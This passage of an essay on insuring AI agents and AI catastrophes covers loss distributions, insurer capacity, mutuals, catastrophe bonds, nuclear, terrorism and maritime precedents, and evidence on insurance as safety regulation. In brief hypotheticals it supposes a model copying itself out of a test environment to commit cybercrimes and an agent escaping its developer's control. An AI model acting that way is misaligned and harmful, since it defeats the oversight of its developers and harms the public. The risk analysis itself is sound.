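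None of this evidence measures α. The lawsuits mostly concern chatbots, and the sums are claims or forecasts rather than payments. Mozilla's figures show how much damage an attacker with such a model might do, but they count flaws that Mozilla repaired. The largest loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the tail of the distribution stays the same. AIUC's incident index rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, and if α is 1.5, that growth alone would make the largest loss about 2.4 times as large.

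An insurer would need far more large losses to estimate the exponent. The standard error of the usual estimate is about α ÷ √k, where α is the estimated exponent and k is the number of large losses. With ten losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% range would run from about 0.6 to 2.4, which includes exponents at which pooling works well and exponents at which it makes the risk worse. With the same estimate, the insurer would need about 35 large losses to rule out both. Trout and colleagues claim only that losses from agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control the worst cases, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

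### The $50 billion line

Trout and colleagues expect private insurance to cover losses only up to $50 billion, which is more than three years of global cyber insurance premiums. US property and liability insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion in capital, but only part of it would be available for AI losses, because it also backs the country's policies on houses, cars and factories, and only the insurers that had sold AI cover would have to pay.

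Insurers have survived losses of about $50 billion. They paid more than $40 billion for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which is over $60 billion in today's money. They had decades of hurricane records, had charged for the risk and had bought reinsurance against it. Before September 11, they also had reinsurance that covered terrorism, but they had little data on such losses and usually didn't charge separately for the risk. They paid their claims after the attacks, then largely stopped selling terrorism cover. The $50 billion line is therefore better read as a guess about how much risk insurers will agree to carry than as the loss that would bankrupt them all.

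Insured damage may also be the smaller part of a catastrophe's cost. September 11 cost the United States roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which Trout and colleagues attribute $14 billion to loss of life and $42 billion to property. Most of the rest was economic activity lost because people cut back out of fear. Insurers made this worse by withdrawing coverage that banks required borrowers to have. Airlines grounded flights and developers halted large construction projects. Trout and colleagues think, by analogy with studies of cyberattacks, that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output over five years. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, but no liability policy would pay for most of the lost output.

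### What model providers have bought

The model providers' own insurance is tiny by comparison. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. The amount was disputed. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) puts the highest figure at $300 million, which would pay 0.6% of a $50 billion loss. At the time, OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors.

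OpenAI had therefore considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to Insurance Journal (2025), which carried a Reuters summary of the same report. It had also discussed forming a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers". Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

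Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. The lawsuit did not involve an AI agent, and the settlement is only 3% of $50 billion. Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given indemnities (promises to reimburse others for certain losses) with no upper limit. An insurer that covered those promises in full would have no limit on its own losses, regardless of how the technology behaved.

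In its October 2026 IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic incident, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors may sue over anything left out. The warning is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is consistent with what Aon said about the supply of cover.

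Anthropic could pay a great deal from its own funds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic is not obliged to keep $50 billion for victims, and if it went bankrupt, they would usually have to share what was left with its suppliers and lenders.

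### Captives, mutuals, pools, bonds and the state

Leung and colleagues suggest judging any new arrangement by which criterion of insurability it relaxes.

A captive makes the premium criterion easier to meet, because the company no longer has to agree a price with an outsider who knows less about its models, and it can build up a reserve in years with few losses. But the company still bears all the risk. If OpenAI paid $1 billion a year into a captive, it would take 50 years to save $50 billion, and if a disaster happened in the third year, the captive would have only $3 billion. A captive also has no reason to be stricter than its owner. Trout wants any insurance requirement for leading developers to rule out captives that cover only their owner.

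In a mutual, several companies own the insurer together and pay for one another's losses. This helps with moral hazard, because each member has money at stake in the others' behaviour, and with estimating the odds of a loss, because the members understand the technology. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes a mutual for the leading AI companies. Dattani wrote it with two colleagues from AIUC, which could expect business from such a mutual. The members' losses could still come at the same time, and there would be very few members to share them. If five developers put in $5 billion each, they would have $25 billion, half of what they would need to reach the $50 billion line. Trout and colleagues want ordinary insurers and reinsurers to contribute expertise to a mutual, but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

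A reinsurance pool spreads each large risk over many insurers. If 50 insurers each take 2% of a $10 billion policy, none can lose more than $200 million on it, so each can accept a policy with a larger maximum loss. A pool might also get insurers out of the trap that Ibragimov and colleagues described, since they would all join together. But it doesn't reduce the total loss or the chance that several of its policies face claims at once.

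Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Suppose an insurer issues a $1 billion bond against an AI disaster. Investors pay the $1 billion into a trust, and the insurer pays them perhaps $80 million a year on top of the interest. If a disaster of the agreed kind occurs, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. If none occurs within three years, the investors get their money back. Investors can lose no more than they put in, and the insurer knows the money is already in the trust.

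Investors still have to judge the odds, and they know much less about a developer's models than the developer does. Some economists hope that the price of catastrophe bonds would reveal how investors rate the risk, but Trout and colleagues doubt that it can replace expensive technical assessment. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and they may suit AI even less. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market, whereas leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release, by one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite. An investor in an AI bond could lose on the bond and on shares at the same time, and would want a higher return for that risk.

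A government can relax the limits on both the largest loss and the premium. It can borrow after a disaster and repay over decades, so it doesn't need to hold capital in advance. Moral hazard remains a problem, since a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to prevent the disaster. Trout and colleagues argue that governments are exposed anyway, because no one would believe a promise never to help. A government that commits to support beforehand can at least charge for it and attach conditions. Private testers can't produce results from classified tests of AI models, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but a government could give insurers summaries of those results.

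### Three schemes that already exist

Governments and industries have combined these structures before. The table gives the current terms of three schemes in round figures.

| | Pays first | Pays next | Above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear accidents | Insurers, up to $500 million | All reactor operators, up to about $15 billion | Congress decides |
| US terrorism | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines covered | Government 80%, insurers 20%, up to $100 billion a year in total | Nobody has to pay |
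| Shipowners' liability | Each club, up to $10 million | All the clubs and their reinsurers, up to $3.1 billion | All the clubs' members, up to about $9 billion |

**Nuclear power.** The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the US nuclear industry insurable by limiting what it could owe. The middle layer of cover is worth about $15 billion, which no one holds in advance. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the operators of about 95 reactors each owe up to $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. (Trout and colleagues put this layer at $13 billion, which seems to predate an inflation adjustment in 2023.) An insurer that had to hold $15 billion at a capital cost of 10% would need $1.5 billion a year, while the operators' promise costs them almost nothing until there is an accident.

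The scheme has worked in that utilities built reactors and private insurers covered them, and Trout and colleagues report that it has made the government a modest profit. But it has never faced a large claim. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the liability insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer. Congress has promised to consider what help is needed if losses exceed the second layer, but it has set no money aside, so victims of a $100 billion accident can't be sure of full payment.

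Reactors are also far easier to insure this way than AI agents. Each has a known address, a licence and a design that changes little for decades. When one fails, the other 94 still make electricity, so their owners can pay their share. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise $15 billion, and $10 billion each to raise $50 billion. Anthropic could afford that today. But a disaster serious enough to trigger the payments might frighten customers and investors away from every AI company and leave the members with the least money when they had to pay.

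Copying is a bigger obstacle. Unlike a reactor, a published model can be copied and run by a company anywhere in the world. The developer can't count the copies or switch them off, and it may be in a country that refuses to join the scheme. A scheme like Price-Anderson might therefore work for a few companies that keep their models on their own servers, but it would not cover harm from stolen or published models.

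Under the nuclear scheme, the operators' insurance pays for a reactor accident whoever was at fault, so insurers don't have to cover the designer, builder and suppliers separately for the same accident. A similar rule would be useful for agents, whatever the size of the scheme, because the developer, deployer and model provider may all buy cover for the same loss. If the law sent catastrophic claims to the model provider alone, an insurer could at least add up how much it might have to pay.

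Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, after more than a year in which many businesses could not buy terrorism cover. Insurers must offer it to commercial customers, and the government shares the cost of large attacks. If an insurer collects $1 billion a year in the relevant premiums and an attack costs it $2 billion, it pays the first $200 million (20% of its premiums) and 20% of the remaining $1.8 billion, or $560 million in total. The government pays the other $1.44 billion.

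The government charges nothing for this in advance. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. That is a little harsh, because after smaller attacks the government has to recover its money through a surcharge on commercial policies. The subsidy is largest for the worst attacks. The government has never had to pay, so this scheme too is unproven in a disaster.

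Insurers can manage terrorism risk partly by location, for example by limiting how many buildings they cover on each block in Manhattan. Distance offers no such protection when two firms use the same AI model. The government's terrorism insurance programme also applies only to events that the government certifies as terrorism. It would not cover an agent that shut down a power grid by mistake, or a criminal who used one to steal money. A version for AI would need a definition of covered events that officials could apply quickly, before anyone knew what had gone wrong. The programme's present limit of $100 billion a year is only twice the amount at which private cover is expected to run out.

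In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) uses shipowners' mutual clubs as the model for insuring AI. A British law of 1854 exposed shipowners to new claims for injuries to crew and passengers and for damaged property. Traditional marine insurers didn't want to cover these claims, so from 1855 the owners formed clubs to insure one another. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million, buy reinsurance together and can collect more money from all their members after an exceptional loss.

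Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources, which large users and the companies that supply them would have to join. Each pool would pay claims of up to $50 million by itself. The pools would share the part of a claim between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover anything above that. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving who was at fault, and the pool could recover money from a member that had broken the rules.

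The clubs are good evidence that competitors can insure one another for 170 years, but weaker evidence about catastrophes. Even their last layer, about $9 billion, is less than a fifth of $50 billion. Most of their largest claims also come from one ship at a time, and a collision in Baltimore doesn't make a ship in Singapore more likely to sink. Afroze's pools divide AI by industry, but a bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all use the same model. A flaw in that model could cause losses in all three pools at once, when each would need help from the other two.

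Maritime law also limits what a shipowner can owe, usually based on the ship's size or value. After the container ship *Dali* destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, its owner and manager asked a US court to cap their liability at about $44 million. So the clubs can handle potentially unbounded losses partly because they pool them and partly because the law limits what victims can recover. Afroze doesn't propose a similar cap for AI, and it isn't obvious that reinsurers would sell unlimited cover above $500 million without one.

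Afroze also goes too far in suggesting that shared ownership removes moral hazard. If 1,000 equal members share a $50 million claim, the member that caused it pays only $50,000. Its incentive to be careful comes from the club's inspections and the higher contributions it will pay afterwards.

### Losses that no one could pay for

All these structures assume that the disaster will leave courts to decide who owes what, banks to transfer the money and people to receive it. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

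A premium for such a loss would compensate no one, but it could still give developers a reason to build safer models if they had to pay more for more dangerous ones. Suppose a developer's work has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million. The premium would equal the expected loss of $8 billion a year. US agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, which would raise the premium to over $80 billion. If the chance were one in 10,000, the premium would be over $8 trillion. Nobody can measure that chance, so the premium would mostly reflect the judgement of whoever set it.

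Private insurers would be poorly placed to set the price of cover against human extinction, because they would never have to pay a claim. Every dollar of premium would be profit, so a rival could always charge less and still make money. Competition would push the price towards zero however great the danger. A government would therefore have to set the charge and collect it as a tax.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, has proposed collecting something similar through the courts after smaller accidents. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the developer had run a one-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The court could order the developer to pay $100 million in punitive damages on top of the $10 million. Developers would then pay for the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to cover, as long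 as smaller accidents give some warning of the largest. The court would still have to estimate the probability of the disaster, probably from a single accident. And because many US states restrict insurance for punitive damages, the developer might have to pay them itself.

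## When has liability insurance reduced harm?

For well over a century, insurers have charged more to cover greater danger, often in trades where accidents were also counted. Insurance seems to have made people safer in some of those trades, but it made them more careless in others.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that insurers, unlike safety agencies, lose money when they misjudge a danger. An insurer that does so either pays more claims than it planned for or charges too much and loses customers.

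An insurer can also let policyholders decide which precautions to take. A regulator has to decide whether every building of a certain type needs sprinklers, while an insurer can offer a discount for them, and the owners who can install them cheaply will do so. Some discounts encourage precautions that protect other people too. Car insurers have often taken 20% off the premium for LoJack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. LoJack also deters theft of other people's cars, so too few owners would buy it without the discount.

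*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) lists seven things insurers do that resemble regulation: pricing by risk, choosing whom to cover, designing policies, managing claims, advising on safety, funding research and working with public regulators. Unlike the other five, funding research and working with regulators can protect people who have never bought a policy.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of this only offsets harm that insurance itself causes. In the pool of 1,000 deployers, the $6,000 safeguard cuts a firm's yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%. Suppose that, without insurance, half the firms would buy the safeguard and the rest would be too confident or too poor to buy it. The pool would then have 15 losses a year. With full cover at a flat premium, no firm buys the safeguard, and losses rise to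 20. If the insurer then inspects its policyholders and gets 300 of them to install it, losses fall to 17, which is three fewer than without the inspections but two more than without insurance. Insurance reduces harm here only if more than 500 firms end up with the safeguard.

Competition makes it harder for insurers to invest in making policyholders safer, because a rival can offer the same firm a lower price the following year. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers as a group also have a long-term interest in keeping risk high, since they need it to stay in business, even though each insurer gains from fewer claims on the policies it has already sold. Other scholars dispute this argument, which is hard to reconcile with the US car insurers' campaign to make airbags compulsory.

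### Trout's account of the balance

Insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect if it reduces harm even after subtracting moral hazard. This is possible only if firms were taking too little care before they were insured. If all 1,000 deployers would buy the safeguard without insurance, there would already be ten losses a year, and insurers could not lower that number by getting every policyholder to install it.

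Firms may take too little care because they are judgment-proof, overconfident, racing a competitor or expecting a government rescue. Trout adds two causes that involve whole industries. A firm that pays for safety research can't stop its rivals from using the results, so each firm does too little research. And an accident at one firm can ruin every firm's reputation, but the firm that cuts corners bears only part of that damage.

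Trout expects insurance to achieve less when the victims are a firm's own customers, because the firm already fears losing their business. People downstream of an oil spill can't punish the oil company by shopping elsewhere. He therefore thinks insurance can help most with rare, very large accidents that harm people who aren't the firm's customers. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a test environment and commits serious cybercrimes.

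Insurers do much more to make the correction for a few large policyholders than for thousands of small ones, because each inspection costs money. They also do more when they can't exclude a potentially ruinous loss. With small, unfamiliar risks, they tend to sell limited cover cheaply and wait for claims before working out the right price. They do badly with harm that takes decades to appear, such as disease from asbestos, because the firm that caused it may no longer exist.

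A liability insurer can also try to prevent lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites research on employment liability insurers, which mainly coached employers to avoid being sued and gave little attention to the employers' treatment of staff. He favours strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, because this leaves lawyers less to argue about.

Trout reports that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, whose members gain directly from one another's care. But careful firms may be more willing to join a mutual, which would make mutuals look more effective than they are. Even sceptics accept that specialist insurers also do well. National compensation funds paid for by a flat tax should do worst, since a careless firm pays no more than a careful one.

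A single insurer for a whole industry keeps all the savings from its safety work, so it should invest more in safety than competing insurers would. But if courts judge negligence by what is normal in the industry, it might resist progress, because one policyholder's better safeguard makes all the others look careless. Some of these factors work against each other, and Trout does not try to measure them, so his framework can suggest where to look but can't settle whether insurance reduced harm in a particular industry.

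### Fuel tanks and oil wells

Some of the best-designed studies that Trout cites concern pollution. A Michigan state fund used to pay to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. When the state ended the fund, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied 14 years of records from individual sites and found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Because they compared private insurance with a government scheme that barely rewarded care, their result is good evidence for pricing by risk but little evidence that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been.

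Judson Boomhower (2019) studied something closer to that comparison. Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond, a guarantee that money would be available if they left damage behind. About 6% of producers soon left the industry, mostly small firms, many with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. This is strong evidence that judgment-proof firms had been taking too little care. A bond differs a little from insurance, because the company that issues it can usually demand its money back from the producer. The producer therefore has less reason to become careless than an insured firm does.

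Insurance has done less well with small, frequent pollution. Trout cites studies in which it made such pollution worse or reduced it only slightly.

### Anaesthetists' closed claims

Medical Economics reports that nearly 8% of closed US malpractice claims in 1970 were against anaesthetists, who make up about 4% of doctors. In the early 1980s, two in every 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic died. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington responded in 1984 by starting a project to study insurers' files on closed claims. Anaesthetists read each file and write a short account of what went wrong, without identifying anyone. A single file may show only a doctor's mistake, but from thousands of them the project found that many patients had suffered because nobody noticed in time that they were short of oxygen.

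Anaesthesia then became much safer. Common estimates of the later death rate are around one in 100,000 or lower, though studies differ in which deaths they attribute to the anaesthetic. Trout and colleagues credit the pooled claims with helping to reduce deaths and making insurance easier to get.

Better equipment is the main rival explanation. Hospitals were adopting the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and monitors of exhaled carbon dioxide. Wood explains in *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* that these devices reveal a lack of oxygen before it causes injury. The two explanations overlap, because Wood used studies of closed claims to argue for the monitors.

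The timing suggests that the equipment explains at least the early gains better than the project's findings do. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* describes results at two insurers. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals, had recorded no major accidents during surgery in some 280,000 anaesthetics since August 1985, and cut its premiums for anaesthetists by 33% in 1989. The other insurer received 27 major claims over oxygen shortage in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. CRICO's clean record began within about a year of the project's launch, too early for the project's findings to explain much of it.

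The claims files can't settle whether liability insurance made anaesthesia safer. APSF (2001) found that insurers paid something on 64% of anaesthesia claims from the 1970s and 45% of those from the 1990s, with a median payment of about $100,000 throughout. Less serious injuries probably explain part of that fall, but doctors who followed the new monitoring standards may also have been easier to defend in court. OpenAnesthesia notes that the project has no count of how many anaesthetics doctors gave, so nobody can calculate a death rate from its records. The project did find out how patients came to harm, which required insurers to open their files and specialists to read them.

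### Safer cars, less careful drivers

US car insurers pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. The insurers that fund it have about 80% of the market, according to Trout, so they get most of the savings from safer cars. He also cites a study in which cars with better-rated headlights had fewer crashes at night.

The government began its crash-test programme in the late 1970s and the institute published its first crash ratings in 1995, although Ben-Shahar and Logue say the institute rated cars long before the government did. The institute did add a harder test, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier, and manufacturers redesigned cars to pass it. Its contribution to safer roads is hard to separate from that of seat-belt laws, campaigns against drunk driving and the government's own standards.

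Car insurance, however, seems to have increased harm. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared US states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory, and found that road deaths rose as more drivers became insured. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit the right to sue after a crash, raised deaths by about 6%. Trout notes that the wider research on no-fault laws finds no conclusive effect on accidents, so the 6% is uncertain. States that changed their laws may also have differed in other ways, though Cohen and Dehejia used statistical methods to allow for this.

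Both effects can be real. During the period studied, an insurer could learn about a driver's habits only from crashes and traffic fines, but it could learn a great deal about a model of car by crashing one into a wall. Publishing the result put pressure on a small number of manufacturers, even though they weren't the insurer's policyholders.

### The nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The operators of US nuclear plants realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspection results to help set premiums.

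INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but Trout describes a case in which it gave the government regulator damaging information about one plant's owner, and the owner's two most senior executives lost their jobs as a result. US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. This shows that the plants became more reliable, which usually goes with safety but is not the same thing.

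It is harder to say how much of this was due to insurance. The government also tightened its rules after the accident and could take away a plant's licence. The operators had been liable for part of the cost of one another's accidents since 1975, under the Price-Anderson scheme, but they founded INPO only after the accident frightened them. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist owned by investors, already covered the plant's liability when the reactor melted down. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better, but fear of a second accident would explain the timing just as well.

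NEIL covers operators' own damaged plants and lost output, while American Nuclear Insurers still covers harm to other people. The industry's most admired insurer therefore provides first-party insurance, in which a careless operator normally suffers some of the loss itself. This makes NEIL weaker evidence about liability insurance than its reputation suggests.

A shared reputation can encourage secrecy as well as safety. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

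### Company directors

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) interviewed people throughout this market and found that insurers hardly monitored companies after selling them a policy, even though the risk of enormous settlements would seem to give insurers a strong reason to do so.

Baker and Griffith blamed the managers who buy the cover, who spend shareholders' money on it and don't want an insurer monitoring them. An insurer that insisted on monitoring would lose the sale. Interviews can't show whether insurance led to more fraud, but they are good evidence of what insurers did, since the insurers had little reason to understate their own diligence. An executive who wants to deploy AI agents quickly may likewise prefer the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

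### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring agents, and the US government once had high hopes for it. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to make the market grow. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe the expectation at the time that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts to firms that used them and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make computers more secure.

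Early cyber insurance mostly paid legal bills, which a good lawyer could reduce without the company improving its computer security. In 2002 California passed the first US law that required companies to tell people when their data had been stolen, and many of those people sued. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute found that a breach cost a company an average of $1.07 million in legal expenses, $990,000 in detection and investigation, and $170,000 in notifying the victims.

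Insurers also struggled to tell secure companies from insecure ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used encryption or multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). A company could truthfully answer yes and still have old accounts that needed only a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication. By the time Travelers discovered that this protected only the firewall, it was too late to prevent the attack. The company agreed to give up the policy.

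Better inspections would have cost money and annoyed customers. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and that insurers feared losing business to less demanding rivals. Most insurers therefore based premiums mainly on a company's revenue and industry. This was accurate enough to keep them solvent, but a company that spent money on better security got little or no reduction in its premium. If insurers of AI agents do the same, a deployer will pay the same $15,600 premium whether or not it buys the $6,000 safeguard.

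#### Lawyers and missing incident reports

The insurers could still have learned from claims, as the anaesthetists did. But after a breach, insurers commonly supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation, partly because legal privilege can then keep the findings out of court. Some of these lawyers don't want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, in case the victims' lawyers get the report. As a result, Schwarcz and Wolff say, insurers' claims files are often unclear about what protection a company had when it was attacked.

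An insurer may be rational to prefer that no frank report is written. Suppose a report would add $300,000 to what its policyholder has to pay in a lawsuit, but would help firms across the market avoid $2 million in losses. An insurer with 10% of the market would save $200,000 in claims, so it does better without the report. A single insurer for the whole market would save $2 million, so it would want the report written. The anaesthetists avoided this conflict by reading files only after each claim had closed and by removing the names.

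#### Ransomware and multi-factor authentication

In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far more than insurers had expected, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Schwarcz and Wolff treat this as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems, and points out that insurers' results have since recovered. The pandemic may well explain much of the rise in 2020 and 2021, but it can't explain claims from 2019.

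Those losses may have made insurers better at regulating their customers' security. They became more willing to refuse cover to companies without multi-factor authentication, and customers had few alternatives because other insurers were also cutting back. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' nervousness with making such controls standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers now require them but say insurers still lack good evidence about which controls matter most.

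Insurers probably deserve some of the credit for the adoption of multi-factor authentication. Refusing to insure firms without it is a much stronger incentive than a small discount, and the control is cheap and easy to describe. But regulators and software companies were promoting it at the same time, and firms had seen what ransomware did to their competitors. Schwarcz and Wolff's two articles don't compare breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones. Their strongest evidence is that pricing rewarded security so little that insurance is unlikely to have had a large effect before the ransomware losses.

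#### How far the comparison reaches

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this history. They think insurers could predict crashes by self-driving cars, which happen in public and leave plenty of data. Mistakes by agents that order supplies or transfer money are harder to predict, because companies can keep quiet about them and experts don't agree on how to prevent them. AI risks also fall under many kinds of policy, so insurers may find it harder to build expertise than they did with separate cyber policies. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer the government to require incident reports, audits and tests soon. Congress passed a broad reporting law for cyber incidents only in 2022, a decade after the Washington meeting.

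Trout's best answer is that a crude premium can still reduce harm. If an insurer charges by how much a company uses its agents, the company has a reason not to use them for work where the benefit is small, even if the premium ignores how carefully the company supervises them. He also notes that insurers can make a safeguard a condition of cover without knowing exactly how much it reduces losses. Requiring multi-factor authentication worked reasonably well. This approach would work less well for agents if the best safeguard changes every few months, because the one an insurer requires in January may be obsolete by December.

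### How agent insurance compares

In the more successful cases, a precaution clearly worked and someone could check that it was in place, such as a newer fuel tank or an oxygen monitor. Specialists in the trade usually did the checking or helped to interpret the accidents, and the people who paid for safety got much of the benefit. A public authority often backed the insurers. The table compares agent insurance with those features. The pattern is only a rough guide because it comes from so few cases, and scholars tend to write about striking successes and failures.

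| Feature | Deployers | Model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms take too little care without insurance | Partly. Customers punish many failures, but small firms may be unable to pay for them | Yes, for rare accidents that harm strangers |
| Policyholders are worth inspecting closely | Mostly no. A thorough audit costs more than a typical premium | Yes |
| Insurers can check a precaution that works | Partly. They can test permissions and backups | Mostly no. Experts disagree about what would prevent a catastrophe |
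| Insurers keep the savings from safety work | No. Policyholders can switch insurer every year | Only if one insurer covered them all |
| The insurer is a specialist or a mutual | Partly. The specialists carry little of the risk themselves | No. The mutual is only a proposal |
| Specialists study pooled claims | No | No |
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Weakly | Strongly |
| A public authority backs the insurer | In some industries | Partly. California makes large developers report risks |

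Deployers of AI agents seem most similar to buyers of cyber insurance. Most are too small to justify a serious inspection, and insurers compete for their business. The most promising tools are therefore cheap conditions that, like multi-factor authentication in cyber insurance, an insurer can check automatically. Examples include a limit on refunds or a block on permanent deletions.

Liability insurance can reduce harm only if insurers offer cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal". An exclusion may discourage a firm from using agents. If the firm uses them anyway, the insurer has no reason to ask how it supervises them.

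Model providers have more in common with the nuclear operators. There are few of them, they understand one another's technology, and a disaster at one could bring strict new laws for all. Insurance might do much to reduce harm here, but insurers have little money at stake, so Trout thinks lawmakers would have to require much more cover. The nuclear operators had the same reasons to cooperate but did little until a reactor melted down in 1979.

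Insurers could also influence model providers without insuring them. Car insurers made cars safer this way by funding the crash-test institute, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund a similar research body for AI agents. It could test popular models for the failures that lead to claims and publish the results, and deployers' insurers could charge less to firms that chose the safer models. The new body would have to repeat its tests with every update, however, because a provider can change its model overnight, while a car's crash rating stays accurate until the manufacturer changes the design.

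## What can liability insurance oversee if only part of the risk is insurable?

Car insurers fund crash tests because they pay claims when cars crash. An insurer whose policies exclude AI catastrophes has no such reason to fund research into them, even if catastrophes account for most of the expected harm.

Suppose a model developer has a 10% chance each year of a $20 million loss and a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 million a year from the smaller loss and $100 million a year from the catastrophe. An insurer that covers only the smaller loss bears about 2% of the total, so it has a financial reason to reduce only that share. A $5 million containment test that halved the chance of the catastrophe would cut expected harm by $50 million a year, but it would not lower the insurer's expected claims.

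Removing the exclusion would barely help, because the policy limit still caps what the insurer pays.

| Policy | Insurer's expected claims a year | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million limit, without the catastrophe | $2 million | 2% |
| $20 million limit, with the catastrophe | $2.02 million | 2% |
| $2 billion limit, with the catastrophe | $4 million | 4% |
| $50 billion limit, with the catastrophe | $52 million | 51% |

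These shares depend on the invented 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were one in a million, the catastrophe would cost only $100,000 a year on average, and the insurer in the top row would bear 95% of the expected harm. How much of the risk an insurer has reason to oversee therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

### Safeguards that reduce both risks

An insurer can reduce the risk of a catastrophe without meaning to, because some safeguards also prevent ordinary losses. Suppose the developer could log everything its agents do and narrow their permissions for $600,000 a year, and that this would halve the chances of both an ordinary loss and a catastrophe. The insurer would save $1 million a year in claims, so it would have good reason to demand these safeguards. Expected harm would fall by $51 million a year, though only about 2% of that reduction would be savings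 to the insurer.

This works only when a safeguard costs less than it saves the insurer. If the same protection cost $3 million, it would still prevent 17 times its cost in expected harm, but the insurer wouldn't ask for it because the insurer would save only $1 million.

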